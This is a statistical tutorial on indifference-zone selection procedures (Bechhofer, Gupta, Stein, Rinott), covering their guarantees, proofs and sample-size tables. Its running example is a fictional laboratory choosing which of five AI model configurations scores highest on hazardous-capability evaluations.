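# Indifference-zone selection procedures: how they work, what they guarantee, and how to set the margin when looking for the most dangerous AI system

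## The problem of picking the top system from noisy scores

Indifference-zone selection procedures are statistical methods for finding the best of several alternatives when every measurement contains random error. The user specifies in advance how often the choice should be correct and the smallest difference worth detecting. The procedure then determines how many measurements to take of each alternative and selects one. These methods belong to ranking and selection, a branch of statistics that Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on ranking and selection*, trace to the farm and clinical trials of the 1950s. Experimenters tested whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect, but rejecting that hypothesis did not identify the best one. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, asked instead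 how many observations are needed to rank the means correctly with a chosen probability if they differ by specified amounts. From the 1990s, the measurements increasingly came from computer simulations, and much of the later theory was developed with simulation in mind. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called best-arm identification.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of five configurations of one AI model is the most dangerous. Configuration A uses a plain prompt, B has a prompt written by a specialist, C adds web search, D adds a tool for running code, and E has both tools and more time to reason. To take one measurement, the laboratory gives a configuration a hazardous task drawn at random from a large pool, and a grader scores the attempt from 0 (no progress) to 100 (complete success). Scores vary between attempts because the tasks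 differ in difficulty and the model's answers to the same task vary. The example and its numbers are fictional and are used throughout the report.

A system is any one of the k alternatives being compared; here k = 5. A system's true mean, μ, is the average score it would reach over unlimited measurements. The standard deviation, σ, describes how far single measurements typically fall from that mean, and in the example it is 20 points for every configuration. The top system is the one with the highest true mean, which here is the most dangerous configuration because the score measures hazard.

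The laboratory can't observe the true means, only the sample means, which are the averages of the scores it has collected. The obvious rule is to pick the configuration with the highest sample mean. Because the scores are noisy, this rule can pick the wrong configuration, and the laboratory needs to know how often that happens.

Suppose there are only two configurations, with true means of 45 and 40, and each is measured n times. The mean of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The difference between two such means has a larger standard deviation, σ√(2/n), because both means contribute error. With 10 measurements each, this is 20 × √0.2, or 8.9 points, so the true gap of 5 points is only 0.56 standard deviations. If the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve, which averages of many independent measurements approximate), the less dangerous configuration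 scores higher in 29% of such comparisons.

With 100 measurements each, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 2.8 points. The gap is 1.77 times that standard deviation, so the wrong configuration leads in 3.9% of comparisons, roughly a seventh of the rate with 10 measurements each.

Having more configurations to compare makes a wrong pick more likely, because each has its own chance of a lucky sample. If one of the five configurations has a true mean of 45 and the other four have 40, the top one has the highest sample mean in only about 43% of experiments with 10 measurements each, so a laboratory would pick the wrong configuration more often than not. With 100 measurements each, the figure rises to about 89%.

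### Why no fixed sample size covers every gap

The figures above assume a gap of 5 points, but nobody knows the gap beforehand. If it is 1 point, measuring each of two configurations 100 times picks the wrong one 36% of the time. Raising the number to 10,000 nearly eliminates the error at that gap, but at a gap of 0.1 points the error is 36% again. Holding the error at 5% takes 87 measurements of each configuration when the gap is 5 points, 2,165 when it is 1 point and about 216,000 when it is 0.1 points, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap (the general formula is Bechhofer's). No sample size fixed in advance can therefore hold the error at 5% for every possible gap.

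With a fixed number of noisy measurements, no selection rule, including picking the highest sample mean, can guarantee a 95% chance of choosing the better of two systems however small the gap between them. As system A's true mean falls past system B's, the rule would have to switch from picking A at least 95% of the time to picking it at most 5% of the time. But the probability of picking A changes smoothly as the true means change, so it cannot drop from 95% to 5% at a single point. Hong and colleagues make the same argument in terms of hypothesis tests. Where the means tie, the probabilities of the two possible errors add up to one, so they cannot both be small.

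Sampling without a preset end partly solves this problem. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) observe in *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best* that finding the single best system for every possible set of means could take arbitrarily many observations, and that designs with a few planned stages cannot do it. Their procedure keeps measuring until the evidence separates the systems. It works whenever all the true means differ, but it may run forever if two of them are equal.

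Bechhofer relaxed the requirement so that the procedure has to find the top system only when it leads by at least a margin, δ, which the user sets to the smallest lead they insist on detecting. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, think it unreasonable to demand a high probability of a correct selection however small the gap is. They give a further reason in a companion tutorial, *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (2018): a simulation represents reality imprecisely, so the best alternative in the simulation may not be the best one outside it. A set of test tasks is also an imprecise representation, and a lead of a tenth of a point on it would hardly settle which configuration is more dangerous in use. In the example δ is 5 points, and a later section discusses how to choose such a number.

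### The correct-selection guarantee

To write the requirement down, number the systems by their true means, from lowest to highest:

μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ … ≤ μₖ

System k is then the top system and system k − 1 the runner-up. The numbering is only a device for the formulas, since the user does not know which configuration carries which number. Correct selection is the event that the procedure picks the top system; if several systems tie for the highest mean, any of them counts. The correct-selection guarantee, as Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, set it out, is

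P(the procedure picks system k) ≥ 1 − α whenever μₖ − μₖ₋₁ ≥ δ

Here α is the error probability that the user will tolerate, and 1 − α is the confidence. With α = 0.05, δ = 5 and k = 5, the laboratory wants a procedure that picks the most dangerous configuration with probability at least 95% whenever that configuration leads each of the other four by at least 5 points. Picking one of the five at random already succeeds 20% of the time, so the confidence must be above 1/k for the requirement to mean anything, as Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015) point out in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*.

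A user who works this way fixes the acceptable error and takes as many samples as that requires, a design that Hong and colleagues call fixed-precision. In a fixed-budget design, the user instead sets the total number of measurements and tries to make the selection as accurate as that budget allows. The guarantee is still used in much the form above. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) applies it to pairs of candidate schedules and lists as a drawback that the number of simulations has no upper limit.

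### The two zones and the hardest case

The margin divides all possible sets of true means in two. The preference zone contains those in which the top system leads the runner-up by at least δ, and the indifference zone contains those in which its lead is smaller. (Usage is not uniform. Hong and colleagues attach the label "IZ" to the set where the lead exceeds δ, which most authors call the preference zone.)

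For two systems, A and B, the zones can be drawn on a graph. The horizontal axis is A's true mean and the vertical axis is B's, both from 0 to 100, so each point is one possible pair of true means. The two means are equal along the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. With a margin of 5 points, the indifference zone is the band around this diagonal where the means differ by less than 5 points. The preference zone is made up of the two triangles outside the band. A leads by at least 5 points in the lower right triangle, and B leads by at least 5 points in the upper left.

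Because the triangles do not touch, a fixed sample size can now work. A rule must pick A at least 95% of the time everywhere in one triangle and at most 5% of the time everywhere in the other. With enough measurements, the probability of picking A changes steeply enough to fall from 95% to 5% within the band between them.

The guarantee does not apply inside the band. The word "indifference" refers to the assumption that the user does not mind which of two systems gets picked if they are less than δ apart. Whether a procedure will still pick a system within δ of the top one (a good selection) depends on the procedure.

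With more than two systems, the zone depends only on the top system's lead over the runner-up, but the chance of a correct selection also depends on the other systems' means. Here are three possible sets of true means for the five configurations, with the probability that the top configuration has the highest sample mean after 100 measurements of each.

| True means, highest first | Zone | Probability of picking the top configuration |
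|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 30, 30, 30 | Preference | 96% |
| 45, 40, 40, 40, 40 | Preference | 89% |
| 45, 44, 40, 40, 40 | Indifference | 62% |

The second row is the slippage configuration, in which every other system lies exactly δ below the top one. ("Configuration" here means an arrangement of true means, not the prompts and tools of the example.) For the rule that picks the highest sample mean, this is the hardest case in the preference zone, because all the other systems are as close to the top one as the zone allows. Kim and Nelson call it the least-favourable configuration. A designer need not examine every set of means in the preference zone, because a sample size that gives a 95% chance of picking the top system in the slippage configuration gives at least 95% in all the others. At 100 measurements each, the example reaches only 89% in the slippage configuration, so the laboratory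 needs more measurements.

Planning for the worst case leads to excess sampling in easier cases. With the means in the first row, 100 measurements would have been enough, but the laboratory cannot know that those are the true means. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier, drawing on earlier work by Wang and Kim, describe this gap between the worst case and the typical one as the largest source of excess sampling in these procedures. They also regard it as inherent in the formulation, since the guarantee has to hold in the worst case as well.

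The slippage configuration is not the hardest case for every rule. Rizvi and Woodworth (1968), in *On Selection Procedures Based on Ranks*, studied a rule that replaces the scores with their ranks in the pooled data and picks the system with the largest sum of ranks. They report a counterexample by Erich Lehmann with three systems and two observations of each. In the slippage configuration, both rivals lie δ below the top system. Moving one rival down to 2δ below should make the choice easier, but the rank rule then picks the top system less often. This can happen because moving one system changes the ranks of all the others. Several authors had claimed guarantees for rank-based procedures by assuming that slippage was the worst case, and Rizvi and Woodworth showed that those claims failed. Anyone who sizes a sample from the slippage configuration therefore needs a proof that it is the hardest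 case for the rule they are using.

### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee is frequentist, meaning that its probability describes how often the procedure would succeed over repeated runs. The true means are unknown but fixed, and only the measurements vary by chance. Suppose configuration E's true mean is 5 points above those of the other four. If the laboratory ran the procedure 1,000 times, with fresh measurements each time, it could expect to pick E at least 950 times.

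The 95% describes the procedure, not how strongly to believe one particular result. If E finishes 12 points ahead of D in one run and 0.3 points ahead in another, the figure is 95% both times, although the first result is clearly stronger evidence for E. Eckman and Henderson point out that the user will probably run the procedure only once, which they consider a potential drawback of the frequentist reading.

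A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that E is the top configuration given this one set of scores. The user starts with a probability distribution over the possible true means and updates it with the scores. This calculation treats the pick as fixed and the true means as uncertain, whereas the frequentist calculation treats the means as fixed and the pick as varying from run to run. The frequentist guarantee does not require a starting distribution.

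The two also differ in whether the user can decide when to stop by looking at the scores. A Bayesian can recompute the probability after every new score and stop once it is high enough. Under a frequentist guarantee, repeatedly checking the data can invalidate the stated confidence. If the laboratory plans 200 measurements of each configuration but stops at 60 because E is ahead, the 95% confidence no longer holds unless the procedure was designed to allow early stopping.

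## Bechhofer's single-stage procedure (1954)

In the early 1950s, experimenters normally compared several means with the analysis of variance, which tests the hypothesis that all the means are equal. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show which mean is highest. Goldsman (2020), in *Comparing Systems*, calls a rejection unsurprising. For example, five different combinations of prompts and tools are unlikely to have exactly the same mean.

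Other statisticians had the same complaint. Duncan (1955), in *Multiple Range and Multiple F Tests*, used an experiment on barley yields to illustrate that the F test, the standard test in the analysis of variance, does not identify which differences between means are significant. Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971) wrote in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* that the experimenter's problems only begin once the test gives a significant result. They list several partial remedies from the years before Bechhofer. Mosteller (1948) tested equality against the alternative that one population had shifted away from the rest, and Paulson (1949) sorted populations into a superior and an inferior group. Bahadur and Robbins, in *The Problem of the Greater Mean*, studied how to choose between two normal populations.

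Bechhofer took problems that experimenters usually handled with the analysis of variance and recast them as decisions about rankings. His paper covers rankings in general, including the special case of picking the single highest mean. It also contains tables of the constant that the calculation requires. Rizvi (1963) still referred readers to these tables nine years later, in *Ranking and Selection Problems of Normal Populations Using the Absolute Values*.

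### The procedure

The procedure assumes that the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and that all k systems have the same standard deviation σ, which the user knows. The user chooses a margin δ and an error probability α, then takes

n = ⌈2h²σ²/δ²⌉

measurements of every system and picks the one with the highest sample mean. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The constant h depends only on k and α.

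For five systems and 95% confidence, h is about 2.16. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a margin of 5, the formula gives 2 × 2.16² × 400/25 = 149.3, so the laboratory takes 150 measurements of each configuration, or 750 in all. It then picks the configuration with the highest average.

The margin δ and the standard deviation σ affect the required sample size only through their ratio, so a margin of 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 requires the same sample as a margin of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. Published tables therefore often give the margin in standard deviations. Goldsman gives an example with four systems, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and 99% confidence, which requires 361 measurements of each system. A margin of 0.6 standard deviations with 95% confidence requires only 24 per system.

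### Why the guarantee holds

The proof, which Kim and Nelson set out in full, starts from the event that the top system k has a higher sample mean than every rival. Write X̄ᵢ for the sample mean of system i. Then

P(pick system k) = P(X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ < 0 for every i < k)

The difference X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ varies around the true difference μᵢ − μₖ with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Subtracting the true difference and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

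Zᵢ = [X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ − (μᵢ − μₖ)] / (σ√(2/n))

In terms of these variables, the first line becomes

P(pick system k) = P(Zᵢ < (μₖ − μᵢ)/(σ√(2/n)) for every i < k)

This probability still depends on the unknown true means. In the preference zone, however, the top system leads every rival by at least δ. Replacing each lead μₖ − μᵢ with δ can only make the condition harder to meet, so

P(pick system k) ≥ P(Zᵢ < δ/(σ√(2/n)) for every i < k)

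The last step uses the sample size. Because n is at least 2h²σ²/δ², the quantity δ/(σ√(2/n)) is at least h, and therefore

P(pick system k) ≥ P(Zᵢ < h for every i < k) = 1 − α

The final equality defines h. The largest of the k − 1 variables stays below h with probability 1 − α, so h is the 1 − α quantile of their maximum.

In the slippage configuration, every rival lies exactly δ below the top system, so replacing the true leads with δ changes nothing and the inequality becomes an equality. Any other arrangement in the preference zone puts at least one rival further below the top, which raises the probability of a correct selection. Slippage is therefore the hardest case for the rule that picks the highest sample mean. In the example, the laboratory's chance of finding the top configuration under slippage is 95%, apart from a tiny gain from rounding n up.

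The variables Zᵢ are correlated because the top system's sample mean appears in all of them. If the most dangerous configuration draws a run of hard tasks, its sample mean falls, which reduces its lead over all four rivals. Each difference has variance 2σ²/n, half from the rival's sample mean and half from the top system's. Any two differences share the top system's half, so their correlation is 1/2.

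Ignoring this correlation would still give a valid procedure, but it would require slightly more measurements. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, so allowing each of the four rivals an error probability of 1.25% would keep the total within 5%, whatever the correlation. This would raise the constant from 2.16 to 2.24 and the sample from 150 to 161 measurements of each configuration.

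### Finding h

To estimate h for five systems by simulation, one can draw five independent standard normal numbers, subtract the fifth from each of the other four, divide the results by √2 and record the largest. After many repetitions, 95% of the recorded values will lie below about 2.16, which is the value of h. Goldsman recommends simulation only as a last resort, since tables and numerical routines are available. Schneider's *cMaxCorrNor* documents one such routine, an R function that takes the error probability, the number of normal variables and their common correlation. For five systems, the user enters four variables, one for each rival, and a correlation of 0.5.

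Goldsman also derives the constant from a single integral. Let x be the error in the top system's sample mean, measured in units of σ/√n. Once x is fixed, the rivals' errors are independent of one another. In the slippage configuration, each rival stays behind with probability Φ(x + √2h), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. All k − 1 rivals stay behind with that probability raised to the power k − 1. Averaging over x, with φ as the standard normal density, gives

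∫ Φᵏ⁻¹(x + √2h) φ(x) dx = 1 − α

which a computer can solve for h.

Authors define the constant h in two ways. Goldsman's h is √2 times the h used here, or 3.06 in the example, so Goldsman writes the sample size as (hσ/δ)², without the factor of 2. Both conventions give 150 measurements of each configuration, but a laboratory that put 2.16 into Goldsman's formula would take only 75, and its confidence would fall from 95% to about 82%.

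### How the sample size grows

The margin has by far the largest effect on the required sample size. The formula gives the following sample sizes for the five configurations at 95% confidence.

| Margin (points) | Measurements per configuration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 190 |
| 5 | 150 | 750 |
| 2 | 934 | 4,670 |
| 1 | 3,734 | 18,670 |

Because n is proportional to 1/δ², halving the margin quadruples the sample, and a margin one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many measurements. Raising the confidence level increases the sample much less. The next table shows the measurements needed per system at a 5-point margin, for different confidence levels and numbers of systems.

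| Confidence | 2 systems | 5 systems | 10 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53 | 109 | 143 |
| 95% | 87 | 150 | 187 |
| 99% | 174 | 246 | 289 |

With five configurations, going from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the permitted chance of error to a fifth but raises the number of measurements of each configuration only from 150 to 246, or about 1.6 times. Reaching 99.9% would take about 385. The number rises slowly because large errors in a normal average are very rare, so a modest increase in h removes most of the remaining risk. For small α, h² grows roughly with the logarithm of (k − 1)/α.

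Because of the same logarithm, adding systems has little effect on the sample needed for each one. A laboratory with 100 configurations would need just under 300 measurements of each, twice as many as with five. The total would still be close to 30,000.

Kim and Nelson describe the procedure as essentially a power calculation, which finds how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. The procedure doesn't adjust to the scores as they come in. With the easier set of true means from the earlier table (45, 40, 30, 30 and 30), 87 measurements of each configuration would give 95% confidence, but the laboratory still takes 150. A configuration that scored near zero on its first 50 tasks would get another 100.

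### When the assumptions fail

Goldsman rates violations of the assumptions by the harm they do, and considers a lack of normality not so bad. Scores between 0 and 100 cannot be exactly normal, but the average of 150 such scores comes close.

He judged that unequal variances are sometimes a big problem. A wrong guess at the common standard deviation also undermines the guarantee. If the true figure is 30 points rather than 20, 150 measurements of each configuration give only about 80% confidence at a margin of 5 points, and the laboratory would need 337 to meet the guarantee. No single-stage procedure can give the guarantee when the variances are unknown.

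Dependent measurements are usually even worse. The formula requires a fresh random draw from the task pool for every measurement. If the laboratory ran 15 tasks ten times each and counted the results as 150 independent measurements, it would understate the error in its averages, because repeating a task reduces the error from variation in the model's answers but not the error from differences in difficulty between tasks.

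Some evaluations score each attempt only as a success or a failure. Sobel and Huyett (1957) developed a single-stage procedure for this case, in which the margin is a difference between success rates. In Goldsman's example, with four systems, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the table gives 212 attempts per system. Bechhofer's formula gives 213 if σ is set to 0.5, the largest standard deviation a success-or-failure score can have.

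With such scores, the experimenter can also stop early without weakening the guarantee. Bechhofer and Kulkarni proposed ending the experiment as soon as the system in second place could at best tie for the lead. In Goldsman's illustration, the leader has 130 successes after 180 attempts and the runner-up has 97. With 32 attempts left, the runner-up can reach only 129, so the experimenter can stop because the remaining attempts cannot change the selection.

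### From a budget to a margin

Often a laboratory knows how many measurements it can afford before it has settled on a margin. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest margin that a sample of n per system supports:

δ = hσ√(2/n)

With 500 measurements in total, each of the five configurations gets 100, and the margin is 2.16 × 20 × √0.02, or 6.1 points. The margin is 8.6 points with 250 measurements in total, 4.3 with 1,000, and 3.1 with 2,000. With 250 measurements, the procedure may therefore miss the most dangerous configuration more than 5% of the time when that configuration leads by less than 8.6 points. A laboratory that can't accept this risk needs more measurements.

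Alternatively, the laboratory can keep the margin at 5 points and calculate the confidence its budget allows. With 500 measurements, this is about 89%, the figure for the slippage configuration at 100 measurements each. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, point out that α and the total sample size correspond one to one in Bechhofer's procedure, so a user can easily turn a fixed-precision design into a fixed-budget one. They object to fixing either quantity in advance, and ask whether α should be the same when an observation costs a hundredth of a cent as when it costs $100,000. They propose minimising the expected cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice. To do this, a laboratory would have to express the harm from overlooking a dangerous configuration in the same units as the cost of a measurement.

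For a given sample size, the user can get a smaller margin by accepting lower confidence. With 100 measurements of each system, lowering the confidence from 95% to 90% reduces the margin from 6.1 points to 5.2. The user must choose before seeing the scores, because a margin picked afterwards to match the observed lead would depend on the same random errors that the guarantee is meant to control.

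### Gupta's subset selection

Two years after Bechhofer's paper, Shanti Gupta proposed a different way to handle small gaps. His procedure returns a set of systems that contains the top one with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true means are. The user doesn't have to specify a margin, and the guarantee holds for any sample size. Rizvi explains that in Bechhofer's approach the user fixes the indifference zone and works out the number of observations, while in Gupta's the number of observations is given and the user works out the constant in the selection rule.

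For normal data with a known common variance, the rule is to keep system i if

X̄ᵢ ≥ (highest sample mean) − hσ√(2/n)

The constant h is the same as Bechhofer's. Suppose the laboratory has taken 50 measurements of each configuration, and the sample means are 31 for A, 38 for B, 36 for C, 41 for D and 44 for E. The allowance hσ√(2/n) is 8.6 points, so the rule keeps every configuration with a sample mean of at least 35.4, which excludes only A. If the same sample means had come from 150 measurements each, the allowance would be 5.0 points and only D and E would remain.

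The proof is shorter than Bechhofer's. The procedure wrongly drops the top system only if some rival's sample mean exceeds the top system's by more than the allowance. With the same variables Zᵢ as before,

P(keep system k) = P(Zᵢ ≤ h + (μₖ − μᵢ)/(σ√(2/n)) for every i < k) ≥ P(Zᵢ ≤ h for every i < k) = 1 − α

The inequality requires only that no other system has a higher true mean than system k, which is true by definition. Bechhofer's proof needed the best system's true mean to be at least δ above the others because that system had to have the highest sample mean. Here its sample mean only has to be close enough to the highest one.

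Gupta's procedure does not guarantee a single answer. Gupta and Panchapakesan report that the expected size of the set it selects is largest, at k(1 − α), when all the true means are equal. With five equally dangerous configurations and 95% confidence, the procedure would return an average of 4.75 of the five. More sampling would not reduce this average, because the allowance shrinks at the same rate as the random differences between the sample means. When the true means differ, larger samples do reduce the set, but the user does not control its size in advance.

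Other rules offer the same guarantee, so statisticians compared them by the size of the sets they return. Seal (1955), in *On a Class of Decision Procedures for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, had already proposed an infinite class of rules that compare each system's sample mean with a weighted average of the others. Gupta's rule belongs to this class and puts all the weight on the highest of the other means. According to Gupta and Panchapakesan, when one system leads and the rest are tied, equal weights come close to maximising the chance of keeping the leader. However, Gupta's rule gives smaller sets on average than equal weights do, unless the lead is close to zero. Gupta and Miescke, in *Optimality of subset selection procedures for ranking means of three normal populations*, concluded from numerical work and large-sample results that for three systems Gupta's rule gives the smallest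 expected set in Seal's class once the sample is large enough.

A set of configurations may be enough if the laboratory can apply the same safeguards to all of them. If it has to choose one for a long and expensive investigation, a set of four still leaves it to choose among them. Bechhofer's procedure always selects exactly one, and Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, showed that its guarantee can be strengthened without lowering the probability that it holds. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, suggest using both approaches, first screening a large field down to a manageable set and then selecting one system from it. Their example is a warehouse with simulations of 25 inventory policies, whose managers regard differences in expected profit below about $10,000 as practically equivalent. The managers don't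 need that figure to screen the policies, only to choose a single one with an indifference-zone procedure.

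## Unknown variances and Rinott's two-stage procedure (1971–1978)

Bechhofer's formula requires the standard deviation σ, which a laboratory testing new configurations of a model rarely knows. The configurations may also differ in how much their scores vary. In Kim and Nelson's example of a simple inventory simulation, the largest variance is almost four times the smallest.

Estimating each configuration's variance from a few pilot measurements and putting the estimate into the formula does not preserve the guarantee. If the laboratory estimates each variance from five measurements, its chance of finding the top one in the slippage configuration drops from 95% to about 86%. When an estimate is too low, the sample is too small, and the extra errors outweigh those avoided when an estimate is too high. The sample size therefore has to allow for the uncertainty in the variance estimates, and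 Kim and Nelson note that this always takes more sampling than if the variances were known.

### Why a single stage is not enough

Edward Dudewicz proved in 1971 that no single-stage procedure can give the correct-selection guarantee when the variances are unknown. Chen and Zhang, in a short history of the problem, note that Bechhofer, Dunnett and Sobel had already mentioned in 1954 the possibility of a two-stage procedure.

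The reason is that any sample size fixed in advance is too small if the variance is large enough. Suppose a laboratory commits to 150 measurements of each of two systems, A and B, with a margin of 5 points. If σ is very large, a shift of 5 points hardly changes the distribution of the 300 scores. Any rule then picks A about equally often whether A or B leads by 5 points, so it cannot meet the guarantee in both cases. The laboratory can tell from the scores that σ is large, but only after it has finished sampling.

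Dantzig (1940) had found the same obstacle in hypothesis testing. He showed that when the variance is unknown, the power of any useful test of whether a normal mean has a stated value (the test's chance of detecting a given departure from that value) depends on σ. An experimenter therefore can't plan the power of such a test without knowing something about σ.

Scores between 0 and 100 are a partial exception, because their standard deviation cannot exceed 50. A laboratory could plan for that worst case in one stage, but it would need about 1,000 measurements of each configuration. Subset selection also avoids the problem, because it can return more than one configuration. Chen and Zhang cite a single-stage procedure by Gupta and Huang (1974) for unknown and possibly unequal variances.

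### Stein's two-stage sample

Charles Stein had published the way around this obstacle in 1945. The experimenter takes n₀ measurements, computes their sample variance S², and uses it to choose the total sample size N. The experimenter then takes the remaining N − n₀ measurements and averages all N. Stein's theorem, as Kim and Nelson state it, is that if N depends on the data only through S², then

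(X̄ − μ) / (S/√N)

has a t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever σ is. The t distribution resembles the standard normal but has heavier tails, which reflect the error in estimating σ. The tails are heavier when n₀ is small.

The theorem depends on the sample mean and sample variance of normal data being independent. A high or low S² therefore gives no information about the error in the first-stage mean. Once S² has fixed N, the overall mean is still normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ/√N. Dividing its error by S/√N instead of σ/√N gives a t variable rather than a normal one.

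The experimenter can now control the error without knowing σ. Suppose the laboratory wants to estimate one configuration's true mean to within 5 points with 95% confidence. It takes 20 measurements and finds S = 20. The t value is 2.09, so it needs (2.09 × 20/5)², or 70 measurements in total after rounding up. If it had known that σ was 20, it would have needed 62. If S had been 40, it would have needed 280.

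S must remain the estimate from the first stage. The theorem no longer applies if the laboratory recomputes the variance after 50 measurements and revises N, or if it extends the sample because of the mean it has observed.

### Dudewicz and Dalal's weighted means

Selecting the system with the largest mean from several requires a statement about all the differences between sample means at once. *A two-sample procedure for selecting the population with the largest mean* (1973) applied Stein's method to this problem and supplied the necessary tables. Dudewicz and Dalal (1975) used a more general form of Stein's theorem, which allows measurements to have different weights.

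For each system, they take at least n₀ + 1 measurements and at least (hSᵢ/δ)². They then choose weights that add up to one, are equal for all first-stage measurements, and satisfy

Sᵢ² × (sum of the squared weights) = (δ/h)²

With these weights, the error in the weighted mean is exactly δ/h times a t variable, Tᵢ. In the slippage configuration, the procedure picks the top system k when Tᵢ − Tₖ < h for every rival i. The unknown variances no longer appear. The constant h then solves

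∫ Fᵏ⁻¹(t + h) f(t) dt = 1 − α

where F and f are the distribution function and density of the t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. For five systems, n₀ = 20 and 95% confidence, h is about 3.26. A configuration with S = 20 needs 170 measurements at a margin of 5 points, compared with 150 when σ is known.

The weights can be awkward. If a configuration has S = 5, the formula gives 11 measurements, but the minimum is 21. An ordinary average of 21 measurements would be more precise than the equation allows, so the weights have to be uneven enough to reduce the precision. One solution gives each of the first 20 measurements a weight of 3.7% and the last one 26%. A laboratory would find it hard to explain why one score counts seven times as much as another from the same configuration.

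### Rinott's procedure

Yosef Rinott returned to ordinary averages in *On two-stage selection procedures and related probability-inequalities* (1978). His paper derives lower bounds on the probability of correct selection and uses them to set the second-stage sample size. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the confidence 1 − α, the margin δ and the first-stage size n₀, and look up or compute the constant h.
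2. Take n₀ measurements of each system and compute each sample variance Sᵢ².
3. For each system, set the total sample size to Nᵢ = max{n₀, ⌈(hSᵢ/δ)²⌉}.
4. Take the remaining Nᵢ − n₀ measurements of each system.
5. Pick the system with the highest average over all its measurements from both stages.

The constant h depends on k, n₀ and α, and solves

∫₀^∞ [ ∫₀^∞ Φ( h / √((n₀ − 1)(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(x) dx ]ᵏ⁻¹ f(y) dy = 1 − α

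Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and f is the density of the chi-squared distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes how sample variances of normal data vary. y represents the top system's variance estimate, and x represents a rival's. *Inferences from Indifference-Zone Selection Procedures* (Chen and Kelton, 2003) refers readers to tables by Wilcox and to a Fortran program, but a modern computer solves the equation quickly.

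For five systems, n₀ = 20 and 95% confidence, h is about 3.39. Rinott's h includes the factor √2, as Goldsman's does, so the comparable figure is 3.06. Suppose the laboratory keeps its margin of 5 points but no longer assumes that σ is 20 for all five configurations, and it measures each one 20 times.

| Configuration | Sample standard deviation | Total measurements | Still to take |
|---|---|---|---|
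| A | 14 | 91 | 71 |
| B | 18 | 149 | 129 |
| C | 20 | 184 | 164 |
| D | 22 | 223 | 203 |
| E | 26 | 311 | 291 |

The laboratory takes 958 measurements in all and picks the configuration with the highest overall average. E gets more than three times as many measurements as A because its scores vary more. After the first stage, the laboratory can test the configurations on separate machines without exchanging results, because each sample size depends only on that configuration's own variance. Kim and Nelson count this as an advantage over procedures that repeatedly compare the sample means.

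### Why the guarantee holds

The proof begins like Bechhofer's, but treats the first-stage variances as given. By Stein's argument, the sample sizes are then fixed and the overall means still vary normally around the true means. Let Zᵢ be the error in the difference X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ, divided by its standard deviation √(σᵢ²/Nᵢ + σₖ²/Nₖ). If the top system leads every rival by at least δ, the procedure picks it whenever

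Zᵢ < δ / √(σᵢ²/Nᵢ + σₖ²/Nₖ) for every i < k

The right-hand side still contains the sample sizes. Each Nᵢ is at least (hSᵢ/δ)², so the right-hand side is at least

Qᵢ = h / √(σᵢ²/Sᵢ² + σₖ²/Sₖ²)

The margin has cancelled out, and only the ratios of true to estimated variances remain. Their distribution depends on n₀ but not on σ.

The next step has to combine the k − 1 comparisons. As in Bechhofer's proof, the variables Zᵢ are positively correlated, but the correlations now depend on the unknown variances. Slepian's inequality (1962) removes this difficulty. For normal variables with non-negative correlations, the probability that all of them stay below given limits is at least the product of the separate probabilities. Therefore

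P(pick system k, given the variances) ≥ Φ(Q₁) × Φ(Q₂) × … × Φ(Qₖ₋₁)

The last step is to average this product over the possible variance estimates. All the Qᵢ contain Sₖ, but once Sₖ is fixed, each depends only on its own rival's estimate, so they are independent. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages, which gives the inner integral raised to the power k − 1. The outer integral averages over Sₖ. The guarantee holds because h is chosen so that the result equals 1 − α.

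Chen and Kelton's outline of the proof replaces all the Qᵢ with a single variable Q. The Qᵢ are distinct variables with the same distribution, and treating them as one would overstate the confidence. The double integral avoids this mistake.

Kimball's inequality (1951) simplifies the averaging. A high estimate Sₖ gives the top system a larger sample and so raises every factor Φ(Qᵢ) together. The inequality implies that the average of such a product is at least the product of the averages. A designer can therefore treat the comparisons as k − 1 separate two-system problems, each with success probability (1 − α)^(1/(k−1)). In the example, this gives the same constant to two decimal places. With n₀ = 5, it gives 4.81 instead of 4.74, which requires about 3% more measurements.

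The proof also assumes that measurements of different configurations are independent. Giving every configuration the same tasks would usually make the comparisons more precise, but it would violate this assumption. Chen and Kelton propose using the Bonferroni inequality, which does not require independence. For ten systems, they look up h at a confidence of 95.11% instead of 95%. They assume that sharing the random inputs makes each pairwise comparison at least as reliable as it would be with independent inputs. Nelson and Matejcik (1995) modified Rinott's procedure for a particular pattern of correlation, and Kim and Nelson report that the modified procedure is robust to departures from that pattern.

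### Choosing the first-stage size

A small first stage gives poor variance estimates, so h has to be larger. The table shows the effect for five configurations at 95% confidence, with a margin of 5 points and a true standard deviation of 20.

| First-stage size n₀ | Constant h | Average measurements per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.74 | 360 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 218 |
| 20 | 3.39 | 184 |
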